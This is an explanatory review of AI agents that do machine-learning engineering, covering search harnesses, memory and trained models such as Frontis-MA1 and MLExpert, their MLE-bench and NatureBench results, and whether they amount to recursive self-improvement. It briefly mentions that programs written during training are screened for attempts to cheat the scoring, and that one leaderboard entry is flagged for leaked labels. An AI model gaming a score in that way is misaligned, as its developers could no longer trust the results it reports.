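A day of this produces far more code, logs and error messages than a language model can use well. Liu, Cai and colleagues found that overly long histories lead to invented facts and unreliable output, so ML-Master passes on only a small part of the record. The model receives insights from its earlier reasoning and feedback from running the code, both for the parent program, so that it can continue that line of work, and for attempts at the same depth in parallel branches, so that it can avoid repeating them. As a result, the model may miss a useful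 lesson from a distant part of the tree.

### The results in 2025

ML-Master averaged 29.3% over three runs, using the open model DeepSeek-R1 and 12 hours for each competition. With OpenAI's o1-preview and 24 hours, AIDE had scored 16.9%, and R&D-Agent, which develops several lines of solutions and combines them, had scored 22.4%. Liu, Cai and colleagues called their result the state of the art, but the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain lists a slightly higher score dated the month before, 31.6% for Meta's AIRA-dojo with OpenAI's o3.

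These figures compare whole packages, each with its own language model, hardware and time limit. ML-Master had half the time of its rivals but ran on an A100, a much more powerful chip than the A10 in the original tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe their setup as slightly inferior overall, partly because three agents shared one machine's memory. Nearly all of ML-Master's lead over R&D-Agent came from harder competitions. ML-Master and R&D-Agent won medals in 48.5% and 48.2% of attempts on the Low tier, and in 20.2% and 8.9% on the Medium tier.

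The fairest comparison is with AIDE on the same DeepSeek-R1 model, which scored 14.7%. ML-Master's medal rate was double that, which suggests that its harness is better, but Liu, Cai and colleagues ran that version of AIDE only once. ML-Master differs from AIDE in its selection formula, its memory and its parallel search, and the first version of the paper has no ablations (experiments that remove one part at a time). We therefore can't tell from the results whether the formula worked through above contributed anything.

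### Longer memory and cheaper experiments

ML-Master 2.0, presented in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), stores much more information, using three levels of memory called experience, knowledge and wisdom. Experience is the full record of the current round of experiments. At the end of a round, a language model condenses that record into a short summary, the knowledge, and deletes most of the original. When the competition is over, the model extracts general advice, the wisdom, which the agent can retrieve for similar competitions later. Zhu and colleagues built the initial stock of advice from 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench.

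ML-Master 2.0 scored 56.4%, almost twice its predecessor's score, but it also had twice the time, two graphics processors instead of one, and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The ablations are better evidence of the memory's effect. On the 22 Lite competitions, the complete agent won 16 medals. It won 13 without the summaries, 12 without the advice from earlier competitions, and five without the record of current experiments, though removing that record also left it unable to revise its code in response to results. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so a difference of three or four medals could be partly due to luck. In one of their examples, the summaries reduce the text the model has to read from more than 200,000 tokens to about 70,000 and the agent wins a medal, but this is the pizza competition, where the data contain the answer.

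The 2026 paper *Why Solve It Twice?* reports an even larger effect from memory. Its agent, HASTE, collects reusable skills as it works through tasks. HASTE scored 40.9% on the Lite set in a single pass with no skills to start from, and 77.3% after several phases of accumulating them. However, some of that gain may come from having more tries. In the original tests, o1-preview's medal rate doubled, from 16.9% to 34.1%, when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight independent attempts with no shared memory.

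Google's MARS is more careful about which experiments are worth their cost. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, kept the tree search but changed the reward to

$$R(v) = G(v)\left[\frac{t(v)}{L(v)}\right]^{-0.07}$$

where $G$ is the program's score, rescaled to lie between the worst and best so far, $t$ is its running time and $L$ is the time limit. If two bird models are equally accurate but one takes an hour to run and the other four, the faster one gets a reward about 10% higher. The penalty is small on purpose. When the researchers more than doubled the exponent, the search drifted toward quick but trivial programs.

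MARS also splits its code into separate modules. It learns by comparing each new solution with the best one so far to work out which change made the difference, and it can use these lessons anywhere in the tree. Of the lessons it applied to improve solutions, 63% came from a different branch, and ML-Master's narrow memory would have missed many of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 3,611 of MARS's explanations of what made the difference and judged that 88% identified the correct cause. People who read 20 of them agreed with 90%.

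*MLEvolve* (2026) replaces the tree with a graph, so a program can descend from more than one earlier program. Its default settings allow 12 hours for each competition, three parallel branches and at most 500 steps. It reached 61.3% in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and later 65.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

### The best scores at the end of 2026

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest medal rate on the full benchmark, 76.0%. The agent, from Google and Johns Hopkins University, had 48 hours for each competition. With the standard 24 hours, it scored 70.7%, level with the agent AIBuildAI-2. The table shows how the highest medal rate has risen since 2024.

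| Agent | Language model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 56.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% |
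| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

The official leaderboard lists an agent called Disarray at 77.8% but flags it for leaked labels, and Chen, Peng and colleagues leave such entries out. They also ran their own agent only once with each time limit. One competition is worth 1.3 percentage points, so small differences near the bottom of the table mean very little. *Praxist* (2026) reports its own results, all from the same machines, separately from the public leaderboard, because teams there run their agents in different ways.

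Pro² Agent spends less of its time rewriting code. Before building anything, it lists the problems that are likely to hold back performance and searches the literature for possible solutions. It gives each solution a degree of confidence, $b$, between 0 and 1, and tests the one with the highest

$$\frac{b}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier attempts at the same problem. A solution with confidence 0.8 to a problem that the agent has already attacked three times gets 0.2, so an untried problem whose solution has confidence 0.5 comes first. The agent changes one thing at a time, then raises or lowers its confidence according to the result. Only after this does it use a tree search, and then just to tune settings and combine models.

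Even the best agents repeatedly fail to win medals in some competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) won medals in an average of 70.2% of the 75 competitions over three runs, and won at least one medal in 54 of them, or 72.0%. These rates are so close that the three runs must have won medals in nearly the same competitions. Repeated attempts, which helped o1-preview so much, would therefore do little for the other 21. More time does seem to help, since Pro² Agent won four more medals when its time was doubled.

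### Stronger models or better search

The best-controlled evidence comes from Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, who ran three harnesses with two generations of Google's Gemini model. Every run had the same hardware and 24 hours for each competition.

| Harness | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% | 9.3 points |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | 13.4 points |
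| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | 12.9 points |

Replacing AIDE with MARS added 20.0 points with the older Gemini model and 23.6 with the newer one. Both gains are larger than what any harness gained from the newer model. The comparison may somewhat overstate MARS's advantage, since its developers ran it.

Over a longer period, newer models have contributed about as much as better harnesses. AIDE scored 8.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 32.4% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a gain of 23.7 points. Switching from AIDE to MARS then added 23.6 points, bringing the score to 56.0%. This split is rough, because it would differ if the harness were changed first and because the GPT-4o runs used a weaker chip.

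Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separated the search policy, which chooses a program to work on, from the operators, the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving it. They combined greedy, tree and evolutionary searches with different sets of operators. With simple, fixed operators, the more advanced searches were not significantly better than a greedy one. The best combination of search and operators raised the medal rate on the Lite set from 39.6% to 47.7%, and Toledo and colleagues stress that the two have to suit each other.

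That raises doubts about ML-Master's design, which uses these simple operators and differs from AIDE mainly in its more advanced search. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues, in their later work on AIRA2, point out that noise in the scores may have hidden the benefit of such a search. With AIRA2's more reliable scoring, the search did matter. AIRA2 uses an evolutionary search, meaning that it keeps a population of programs and produces new ones from one or two good parents. The complete agent averaged the 71.8th percentile on the leaderboard after 24 hours. When eight workers instead started from scratch each time and kept the best result, it averaged only the 64.0th, and the gap grew from 7.8 points to 10.8 after 72 hours.

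Other parts of AIRA2 mattered more than its evolutionary search. Going back to scores that the agents reported themselves and using one GPU instead of eight each lowered performance by 15.0 points at 24 hours. Going back to fixed operators lowered it by 3.2. Moving from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1 added 9.7 points and raised the medal rate on these 30 competitions from 57.8% to 72.2%. This minor model update therefore helped somewhat more than the whole evolutionary search, but less than reliable scoring.

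Much of the rest may depend on where the search begins. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared the first complete solutions from Pro² Agent, before any score-based revision, with those from a plain coding agent using the same models. On the Lite set, the plain agent's first solutions won medals in 12.1% of attempts and Pro² Agent's in 57.6%. The plain agent reached only 30.3% after five programs. An agent that only looked up relevant methods beforehand won medals with 28.8% of its first solutions, so most of Pro² Agent's advantage seems to come from working out what makes the task difficult.

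None of these comparisons can rule out that newer models know more about the competitions themselves. Discussions of the winning solutions have been online for years, and a model that has learned from them would write better first drafts. On MLE-bench, that knowledge would look the same as greater engineering skill, but it would not help with a problem that nobody has solved yet.

The improvement in the agents' language models came from the developers who released stronger ones. ML-Master and its successors can add to their memories, but they finish a competition with the same model they started with. For Frontis-MA1, Yang and colleagues instead trained the model on the engineering work itself.

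## Frontis-MA1: training the model that does the engineering

Training changes a language model's parameters, so the model keeps what it learns from one competition when it starts the next. Frontis-MA1, which Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University released in July 2026, was trained to do machine learning engineering. When both models used the same search procedure, Frontis-MA1 won 40 medals in 66 attempts on MLE-bench, and the model it was trained from won 26. This is good evidence that training on the scores of finished programs can make a model a better engineer. Recursive self-improvement would also require using Frontis-MA1 to build its successor, which its developers did not do.

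### Learning from experiments that take hours

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) made an early effort to train a model on this kind of work. They used online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from new attempts it makes during training. The obstacle was time, because each experiment takes minutes or hours to score and a full attempt at a competition includes many experiments.

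Their solution was to train on single steps. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, first worked through nine tasks many times over and left 10,000 records of its attempts. An open model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate them. For reinforcement learning, that model started from a situation somewhere in the records, took one action and received a reward. Training maximised

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_e},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

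Here $s$ is a situation drawn from the stored records $d^{\pi_e}$, $a$ is the action that the model $\pi_\theta$ chooses, and $R$ is the reward. Because the situations already exist, each lesson needs at most one new experiment. An invalid action or a coding error earns −1. A valid action that leaves the code alone earns 0, and so does running out of memory. A successful edit earns

$$\frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}}$$

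where $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the score of the starting script, and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. If the starting script identifies 60% of bird recordings and the best human entry 90%, an edit that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% earns 0.2.

On ten tasks it had not trained on, ML-Agent improved the starting scripts by 15.9% on average, compared with 2.9% for a version trained on whole attempts. ML-Agent's average depends heavily on two tasks, one on denoising and one on whales, which account for almost four-fifths of the total gain. Training on more tasks also seemed to help. With three, six and nine tasks, reinforcement learning raised the average improvement to roughly 3%, 6% and 16%.

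Stored situations come from another model, so ML-Agent never practised recovering from its own characteristic mistakes. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds new exercises during training. Whenever the model runs a program, the result becomes a new exercise, which is to debug the program if it crashed or improve it if it worked.

This soon produces far more exercises than anyone can afford to run. Many of them are also useless for GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that they used, which makes several attempts at an exercise and compares each with the group's average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing. Cai and colleagues therefore favour exercises with a high value of

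$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \sigma(x)\,\bigl(1 - \mu(x)\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the latest group of attempts. (They also cap both factors.) If four attempts earn 0.8 and four earn 0.2, the value is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If all eight earn 0.9, or all eight fail, it is zero. On MLE-bench Lite, this method raised the medal rate of a 30-billion-parameter model from 27.27% to 51.52%. Plain GRPO reached 34.85% with the same number of training steps.

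Two later methods deal more directly with the time experiments take. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) penalizes each action for its running time by replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the time taken and $\hat{\rho}$ is an estimate of the reward that good programs earn per unit of time. If $\hat{\rho}$ is 0.1 an hour, a program that earns 0.80 in one hour is worth 0.70, and a program that earns 0.85 in four hours is worth only 0.45. Within the same time budget, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way earned 19.2% more on MLE-bench tasks than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. *MLE-World* instead predicts what a program would print if it ran, so an agent can write several candidates at each step and run only the one with the best prediction.

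### Building and filtering 5,758 tasks

Yang and colleagues built a far larger collection for Frontis-MA1. They selected 156 tasks by hand from existing papers and benchmarks. Another 2,240 come from Kaggle competitions, and 3,362 come from Kaggle datasets, for which an automated system also had to invent the question.

For each competition, the pipeline downloads the files, inspects samples of the data and writes a task description. It then writes one program that splits the labelled data and hides the test answers, and another that scores an entry. It runs both programs and uses any error messages to repair them. If they still fail after a limited number of tries, the pipeline drops the task.

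A task can run without errors and still be worthless, for instance if a trivial rule solves it or the data give away the answers. A language model therefore reviews each package. It assesses the task's difficulty and checks whether the task makes sense, has enough data, and uses the source files properly. It also checks the data for errors and leaks. Only tasks that get its top recommendation stay in the collection.

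This review probably misses some faults. People removed six of 160 MLExpert tasks after the automatic checks, and at the same rate around 200 faulty tasks would remain here. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, since 87% of the tasks involve predicting a category or a number.

### Four operations and the programs that teach them

Frontis-MA1 learned four operations: draft, debug, improve and crossover. The first three are the same changes that ML-Master makes to its programs. Crossover combines two existing programs into a new one.

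One of Frontis-MA1's runs on MLSP 2013 Birds, a bird-recording competition, shows how the operations work together. Debug first produced a valid entry. Improve and crossover then built several audio models and combined their strengths, contributing 91.9% of the total gain on the validation data. In its best of three runs, Frontis-MA1 finished ahead of 89% of the human entrants and won silver, while the other models Yang and colleagues compared it with won no medal. They picked this case to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how a typical run goes.

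Like ML-Agent, Frontis-MA1 trains on one operation at a time. This avoids waiting for a whole 12-hour search, and different search methods can use the resulting skills.

Yang and colleagues first trained Frontis-MA1 to imitate solutions written by other models. Most came from GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a small share came from an older Qwen model. The team ran every program in a sandbox and kept only the best few for each task, which left 17,245 complete solutions.

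Complete solutions don't show how to revise a program, so GLM-4.7 also ran evolutionary searches. Yang and colleagues kept only the search sequences that ended in a medal-level program. Each improvement also had to beat its parent, and each crossover had to beat the better of its two parents. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the longer sequences and removed steps that had contributed nothing to the final program, such as blind retries. The searches added 9,014 examples, bringing the total to 26,259, of which 74.0% are drafts and only 2.8% are crossovers.

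### From scores to training weights

Yang and colleagues summarise imitation and reinforcement learning in one formula. For a batch of $N$ programs, both reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\log P_\theta(y_i \mid t_i, o_i, k_i)$$

- $t_i$ is the task, with its description and data.
- $o_i$ is the operation, for example improve.
- $k_i$ is the context, meaning any parent programs and the results of running them.
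- $y_i$ is the program that a model wrote in response.
- $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that program.
- $w_i$ is the weight that the program earns from its score in the sandbox.

Because of the minus sign, reducing $L$ raises the probability of programs with positive weights, especially those with the largest weights. In imitation, programs that pass the filter get a positive weight and the others are left out. In reinforcement learning, Frontis-MA1 writes the programs itself, and the weight can be negative. A negative weight makes similar programs less likely.

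The weight can't simply be the raw score, because competitions use different metrics. Yang and colleagues turn every metric so that higher is better, and rescale it to

$$r = f^{\alpha}, \qquad f = \frac{x - x_{\text{low}}}{x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $x$ is the score, $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the scale, and $f$ is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The exponent $\alpha$ can stretch the scale at one end. As the model improves, a fixed scale gives rewards that are hard to tell apart. For example, if the scale runs from 50% to 100% accuracy and $\alpha = 1$, bird classifiers with 90% and 92% accuracy get rewards of 0.80 and 0.84.

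The scale therefore changes as the model's scores improve. Its top is the best score so far, and its bottom is a little below the 16th best. If the best score is 92% and the 16th best is 88%, the scale runs from 87% to 92%. The two classifiers now get clearly different values, 0.6 and 1.0.

One more step turns rewards into weights. For a group of $G$ programs written for the same problem, the weight of program $i$ is

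$$A_i = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(\beta r_j)} - 1$$

The exponential makes high rewards count for much more than moderate ones, and $\beta$ controls how much more. Suppose four bird classifiers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Yang and colleagues' rule for setting $\beta$ gives about 3.8, and the weights are roughly 9.4, −0.4, −0.9 and −0.95. Plain GRPO would give 1.4, 0.4, −0.7 and −1.2, so it would also encourage the second-best program. The steeper weighting suits a search that may write hundreds of programs and submit only one. If every program had to be reasonably good, weights closer to GRPO's would be better.

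Each round of reinforcement learning produces 16 programs for each of 16 problems. A second language model first checks the programs for attempts to cheat the scoring. If the trainer waits for the slowest program, a round takes 97 minutes on average. Yang and colleagues cut the average to 51 minutes by letting the trainer use each problem's 16 programs as soon as they had all finished.

### The search that uses the trained model

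During a competition, a separate program called OpenMLE-Evo chooses the operation and the parent programs, and Frontis-MA1 writes the new code. Most evolutionary searches favour parents with high scores. OpenMLE-Evo picks a parent with a probability that rises with

$$U_i = \lambda_s \tilde{s}_i + \lambda_\Delta \tilde{\Delta}_i + \lambda_n \nu_i$$

where $\tilde{s}_i$ is the program's rescaled score, $\tilde{\Delta}_i$ is how much it improved on its own parent, and $\nu_i$ is higher if few earlier programs used the same kind of method. In a competition to detect whale calls, the weights were 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. One program ranked only sixth by score but had improved more than any other. The two extra terms raised its chance of selection from 10.5% to 17.1%, and its next version became the best so far.

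OpenMLE-Evo also limits how much the model reads. To improve a program, the model gets that program, its three most recent ancestors, up to three related programs, and a summary of the whole search. For debugging, OpenMLE-Evo looks up earlier cases of the same error. With the same trained model, it used 42% fewer tokens than AIRA-Evo, an earlier search that passed on much longer histories, and won 40 medals to AIRA-Evo's 35.

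A stronger version, OpenMLE-Evo-Max, adds general advice drawn from public competition material and runs several branches at once.

### Results on MLE-bench Lite

Every run had a budget of 12 hours per competition on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, limited to half its usual memory. The stronger search could split the same amount of computing across several cards. The cards run only the programs that the agent writes. The language model runs elsewhere, and the budget does not include the computing it uses.

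| Model | Harness | Medals | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the base model | OpenMLE-Evo | 26 of 66 | 39.39% |
| GLM-4.7, the main teacher | OpenMLE-Evo | 34 of 66 | 51.52% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo | 40 of 66 | 60.61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenMLE-Evo | 44 of 66 | 66.67% |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 44 of 66 | 66.67% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 47 of 66 | 71.21% |
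| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 15 of 22 | 68.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16 of 22 | 72.73% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 16 of 22 | 72.73% |

The 66 attempts are three runs through the same 22 competitions, so they provide less information than 66 separate competitions would. Only one set of medal totals per system fits the published averages and standard deviations. The base model won 7, 9 and 10 medals in its three runs, and Frontis-MA1 won 11, 14 and 15 with the same search, so its worst run beat the base model's best. Yang and colleagues also trained a second model from an older Qwen base, and its total rose from 23 medals to 35. The effect of training looks real, although its size is uncertain.

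The lead over GPT-5.5 is much less secure. With the stronger search, Frontis-MA1 won 13, 17 and 17 medals in three runs, an average of 15.7, while GPT-5.5 won 15 in its only run. Frontis-MA1 also used a specialised search with advice from other competitions, whereas GPT-5.5 used Codex, OpenAI's general coding harness. With the standard OpenMLE-Evo search, Kimi K2.6 and several other general models did better than Frontis-MA1. Even so, Frontis-MA1, with 35 billion parameters, came within one medal of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

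The search's contribution is harder to determine. With four other models, OpenMLE-Evo scored between 3 and 8 percentage points higher than Claude Code or Codex, but a single medal in one run adds 4.5 points, and the general harnesses ran only once. Du and colleagues later tested the same Qwen base model with Claude Code and got 42.4%, slightly more than its 39.39% with OpenMLE-Evo. Their programs ran on a much more powerful H200 chip, so this doesn't show that the specialised search is useless, but it leaves open how much an untrained model gains from it. There is also no result for the base model with OpenMLE-Evo-Max, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise from 39.39% to 71.21% came from training and how much from search.

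### Overlap between training and test tasks

If a training task came from one of the 22 test competitions, a medal in that competition might reflect memory rather than skill. Yang and colleagues therefore removed overlapping competitions before training, and removed related material from the advice used by the stronger search. Such overlap can be large. Cai and colleagues discarded 68 tasks from a public collection because they also appeared in MLE-bench, which left 134.

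Removing the competitions does not remove similar ones, since two organisers can pose nearly the same problem with different photographs. The base model may also have been trained on text about the test competitions before Yang and colleagues began, but this should not much affect the gain from training, because both models in that comparison share the advantage. It is a bigger concern in comparisons with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3, whose developers used different data.

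### Transfer to published science

NatureBench is a useful further test because its tasks come from research papers in *Nature* and related journals. An agent gets the data from a paper, without its method, and four hours to match the published result. The benchmark measures the gap as

$$g = \pm\,\frac{m - m_{\text{SOTA}}}{\lvert m_{\text{SOTA}}\rvert}$$

where $m$ is the agent's result and $m_{\text{SOTA}}$ is the paper's. The sign is chosen so that a positive $g$ means the agent did better. Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of ten tasks, NatureBench Lite, and counted how often $g$ was at least zero.

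With OpenMLE-Evo, the base model matched the published result on five of the ten tasks and Frontis-MA1 on seven, which is the reported rise from 50% to 70% through training. The base model with the older AIRA-Evo search matched only two, so better search accounts for the rise from 20% to 50%. With so few tasks, a difference of two could easily be luck. The improvement from search also depends on AIRA-Evo being a weak baseline, since the same base model matched four tasks when Du and colleagues ran it with Claude Code.

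Frontis-MA1 is further behind the best models here than on MLE-bench. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both matched the published results on all ten tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 beat them by more than 10% on seven tasks, while Frontis-MA1 did so on three. Eight of the ten tasks require a category or a number as the answer, as most of the training tasks do. The results are therefore modest evidence that Frontis-MA1 can do familiar work in unfamiliar subjects, but they don't test whether it can do other kinds of research.

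### Evolution, meta-evolution and the missing step

Yang and colleagues place their work in a progression of three stages. In evolution, an AI system like ML-Master repeatedly changes a candidate, such as a bird classifier, based on how well it performs. In meta-evolution, the model that proposes changes is trained on records of earlier ones. In recursive self-improvement, each improved system improves the process that produces its successors.

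Frontis-MA1 reaches the second step, in which the model that writes bird classifiers has itself been improved. But people designed the training procedure, and Frontis-MA1 changed none of it. The base model came from the Qwen team, most of the examples came from GLM-4.7, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped select them. Yang and colleagues wrote the rewards, the training code and the search. The smaller Frontis-MA1-30B is a companion model with its own Qwen base, and it did not help build the 35-billion-parameter model.

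Reinforcement learning contains a loop of a kind. Frontis-MA1 writes programs, training updates its parameters based on their scores, and the updated model writes the next programs. As with AlphaZero, though, the training rule stays the same, and the loop ends when the developers stop training.

Researchers could begin to fill the gap by training two new models from the same base with the same amount of compute, one taught by Frontis-MA1 and the other by GLM-4.7, Frontis-MA1's own main teacher. With the same search, Frontis-MA1 won 40 medals and GLM-4.7 won 34, so Frontis-MA1 might write better training examples. If the model it taught won more medals than the other, some of Frontis-MA1's improvement would have passed to a successor through its data. In a harder experiment, Frontis-MA1 would rewrite the training code, and researchers would test whether the resulting model was better at rewriting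 it again. Yang and colleagues report neither experiment.

### MLExpert and the choice of experiments

MLExpert, released by Du and colleagues in October 2026, starts from the same Qwen base model as Frontis-MA1 but gives the model more control. With Frontis-MA1, outside code decides which program to work on and which operation comes next. MLExpert decides when to examine the data, which experiment to run, whether to return to an older program, and what to submit. It can also discard a score inflated by a leak. The harness only stores the history and provides the tools.

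In reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues treat everything the model has done since the last experiment as one window and give every action in it the same reward:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's code fails | −1.0 |
| The code runs but produces no entry that can be scored | −0.6 |
| Valid entry below medal level | −0.4 + $T$ |
| Bronze or silver level | 1.0 + $T$ |
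| Gold level | 2.0 + $T$ |

$T$ is 0.2 if the score beats the previous valid entry, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if there is no change or nothing to compare. If a bird classifier improves to bronze level, every decision that led to it therefore earns 1.2, including any that were useless. This is crude, but the feedback arrives after each experiment instead of at the end of the day. The trainer spent 39% of its time waiting for data, compared with 88% when Du and colleagues used GRPO on whole attempts.

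A long attempt can span several model updates, so some of its actions come from an older version of the model. Du and colleagues correct for this by comparing how likely each token was under the two versions and ignoring tokens where the difference is too large. The medal rate fell from 72.7% to 65.2% without this correction, and to 66.7% without $T$.

MLExpert's 72.7% is 48 medals in 66 attempts, up from 25 for the base model and almost the same as Frontis-MA1's 47 with the stronger search. The two systems had equal time but very different chips, so we can't tell from these totals which approach is better. MLExpert still won medals in 69.7% of attempts when it was moved to Claude Code, a general harness it had not trained with, compared with 42.4% for the base model. Most of its skill must therefore be in the model and not in Du and colleagues' own harness. Yang and colleagues did not report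 a similar test on MLE-bench for Frontis-MA1.

On NatureBench Lite, also with Claude Code, MLExpert matched or beat the published result on seven of the ten tasks, and beat it by more than 10% on five of those. The base model matched or beat it on four, but never by more than 10%. MLExpert's result comes from a single run through the tasks.

In the MLSP 2013 Birds competition, Du and colleagues measured the entries by ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. After imitation alone, the model improved its first solution from 0.60 to 0.88. After further training with reinforcement learning, it went from 0.58 to 0.964. The first solutions were about equally good, so in this competition the model had mainly learned from the further training to keep finding improvements. It began with hand-designed audio features, switched to a network already trained on sound, and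 later replaced that with a stronger one.

MLExpert made those choices itself, but only within the competition. Du and colleagues wrote the reward and the training algorithm, which MLExpert could not change.

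## AI4AI-Bench: whether agents can improve a training algorithm

For *AI4AI-Bench*, released in August 2026, Chi, Li and colleagues had agents try to improve the training algorithm, a task that MLExpert's developers had kept for themselves. Each agent had four hours to work on the code that trains a model. A few improvements were very large, but more than two-fifths of attempts produced a worse model than the original code did, or no model at all. Most submissions changed things like the length of training but not how the model learns.

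### Systems, data and algorithms

Chi and colleagues divide the work that agents could automate into three levels. Systems engineering makes a computation run faster on the hardware. Data work selects, cleans or creates the examples a model learns from. Algorithmic design changes how the model learns from those examples, for instance by changing the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. They think most compounding has to come from algorithmic design because the other levels run into limits.

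The limit for systems engineering is the chip, since a program that already uses all of its computing power or memory bandwidth can't go any faster. For data, they point out that human text is finite, that synthetic text largely repeats what a model already knows, and that more data brings diminishing returns. The avoidable part of a model's error shrinks roughly as

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\beta}$$

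where $D$ is the amount of data and $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Halving the avoidable error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data, which is four times as much if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 16 times if it is 0.25. A better algorithm, on the other hand, gets more out of the same computing power in every later training run. Adam, a widely used rule for updating parameters, has been doing so for years.

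This is a good argument for improving algorithms, but it overstates the limits on the other levels. A faster program also speeds up every later run on the same kind of chip, and new chips raise the limit on speed. A good dataset can likewise be used to train a successor. The power law describes the effect of adding more data, which is little evidence about the effect of choosing better data. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents choose which mathematics examples to train on while the model and the training procedure stayed fixed. On four tests that the agents never used during the research, the model trained on their selection averaged 65.6%, against 59.7% with a random selection.

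The claim that most compounding must come from algorithms remains a conjecture, because Chi and colleagues don't measure how much each level has contributed to past progress. A more modest claim is enough to justify their benchmark. If agents can't improve a training algorithm, people still have to do an important part of AI development, and the coverage condition fails.

### Ten repositories and a hidden score

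Each of the ten tasks gives the agent a research repository with working training code, a starting model, and a proxy metric that takes little compute. The agent has four hours on one B300, a powerful data-centre chip, to read the code, change it, and test its ideas on the proxy as often as it likes. It submits only source code, so nothing it trained carries over. Chi and colleagues then run the code from the beginning for up to 12 hours. An evaluator the agent never had access to scores the last three saved versions of the model, and the best score counts. The original code goes through the same procedure.

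One task is to train a small Qwen model to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The untrained model solves 60 of the 512 final boards, and the repository's own reinforcement learning raises this to 87. The agent can test its changes only on other boards. In another task, the proxy and the final score come from different mathematics tests, so the agent has to judge whether a better proxy score will carry over to the final one.

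Two repositories do no training. One averages the parameters of 72 image models to make a single better model. The other prunes about 70% of a language model's parameters in one pass.

The ten metrics have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert them to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing about the task scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric allows scores 1. A submission that beats the original scores

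$$\sigma(x) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*) - \varphi(x_b)}$$

where $x$ is its result, $x_b$ is the original's result and $x^*$ is the optimum. The function $\varphi$ leaves most metrics as they are, apart from reversing those where lower is better.

The pruning task uses perplexity, for which $\varphi(x) = -\ln x$. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A perplexity of 13 means it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 13 equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The original method leaves the pruned model at 53.4, and the best submissions reached 13.0. The share of the distance they closed is

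$$\frac{\ln 53.4 - \ln 13.0}{\ln 53.4 - \ln 1} \approx 0.36$$

and the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.42. Without the logarithm, the same result would appear to close 77% of the distance.

On this scale, a submission can score at most 0.1 below the original but up to 0.9 above it, so a few large gains can lift the average well above 0.1 even if most attempts achieve little.

### What 290 attempts achieved

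Chi and colleagues tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Each of the 29 resulting configurations tried all ten tasks. The table compares the original code with the best of the 29 results on each task.

| Task | Final metric | Original | Best result | Score of best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training for coding | Problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.111 |
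| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban | Boards solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.000 |
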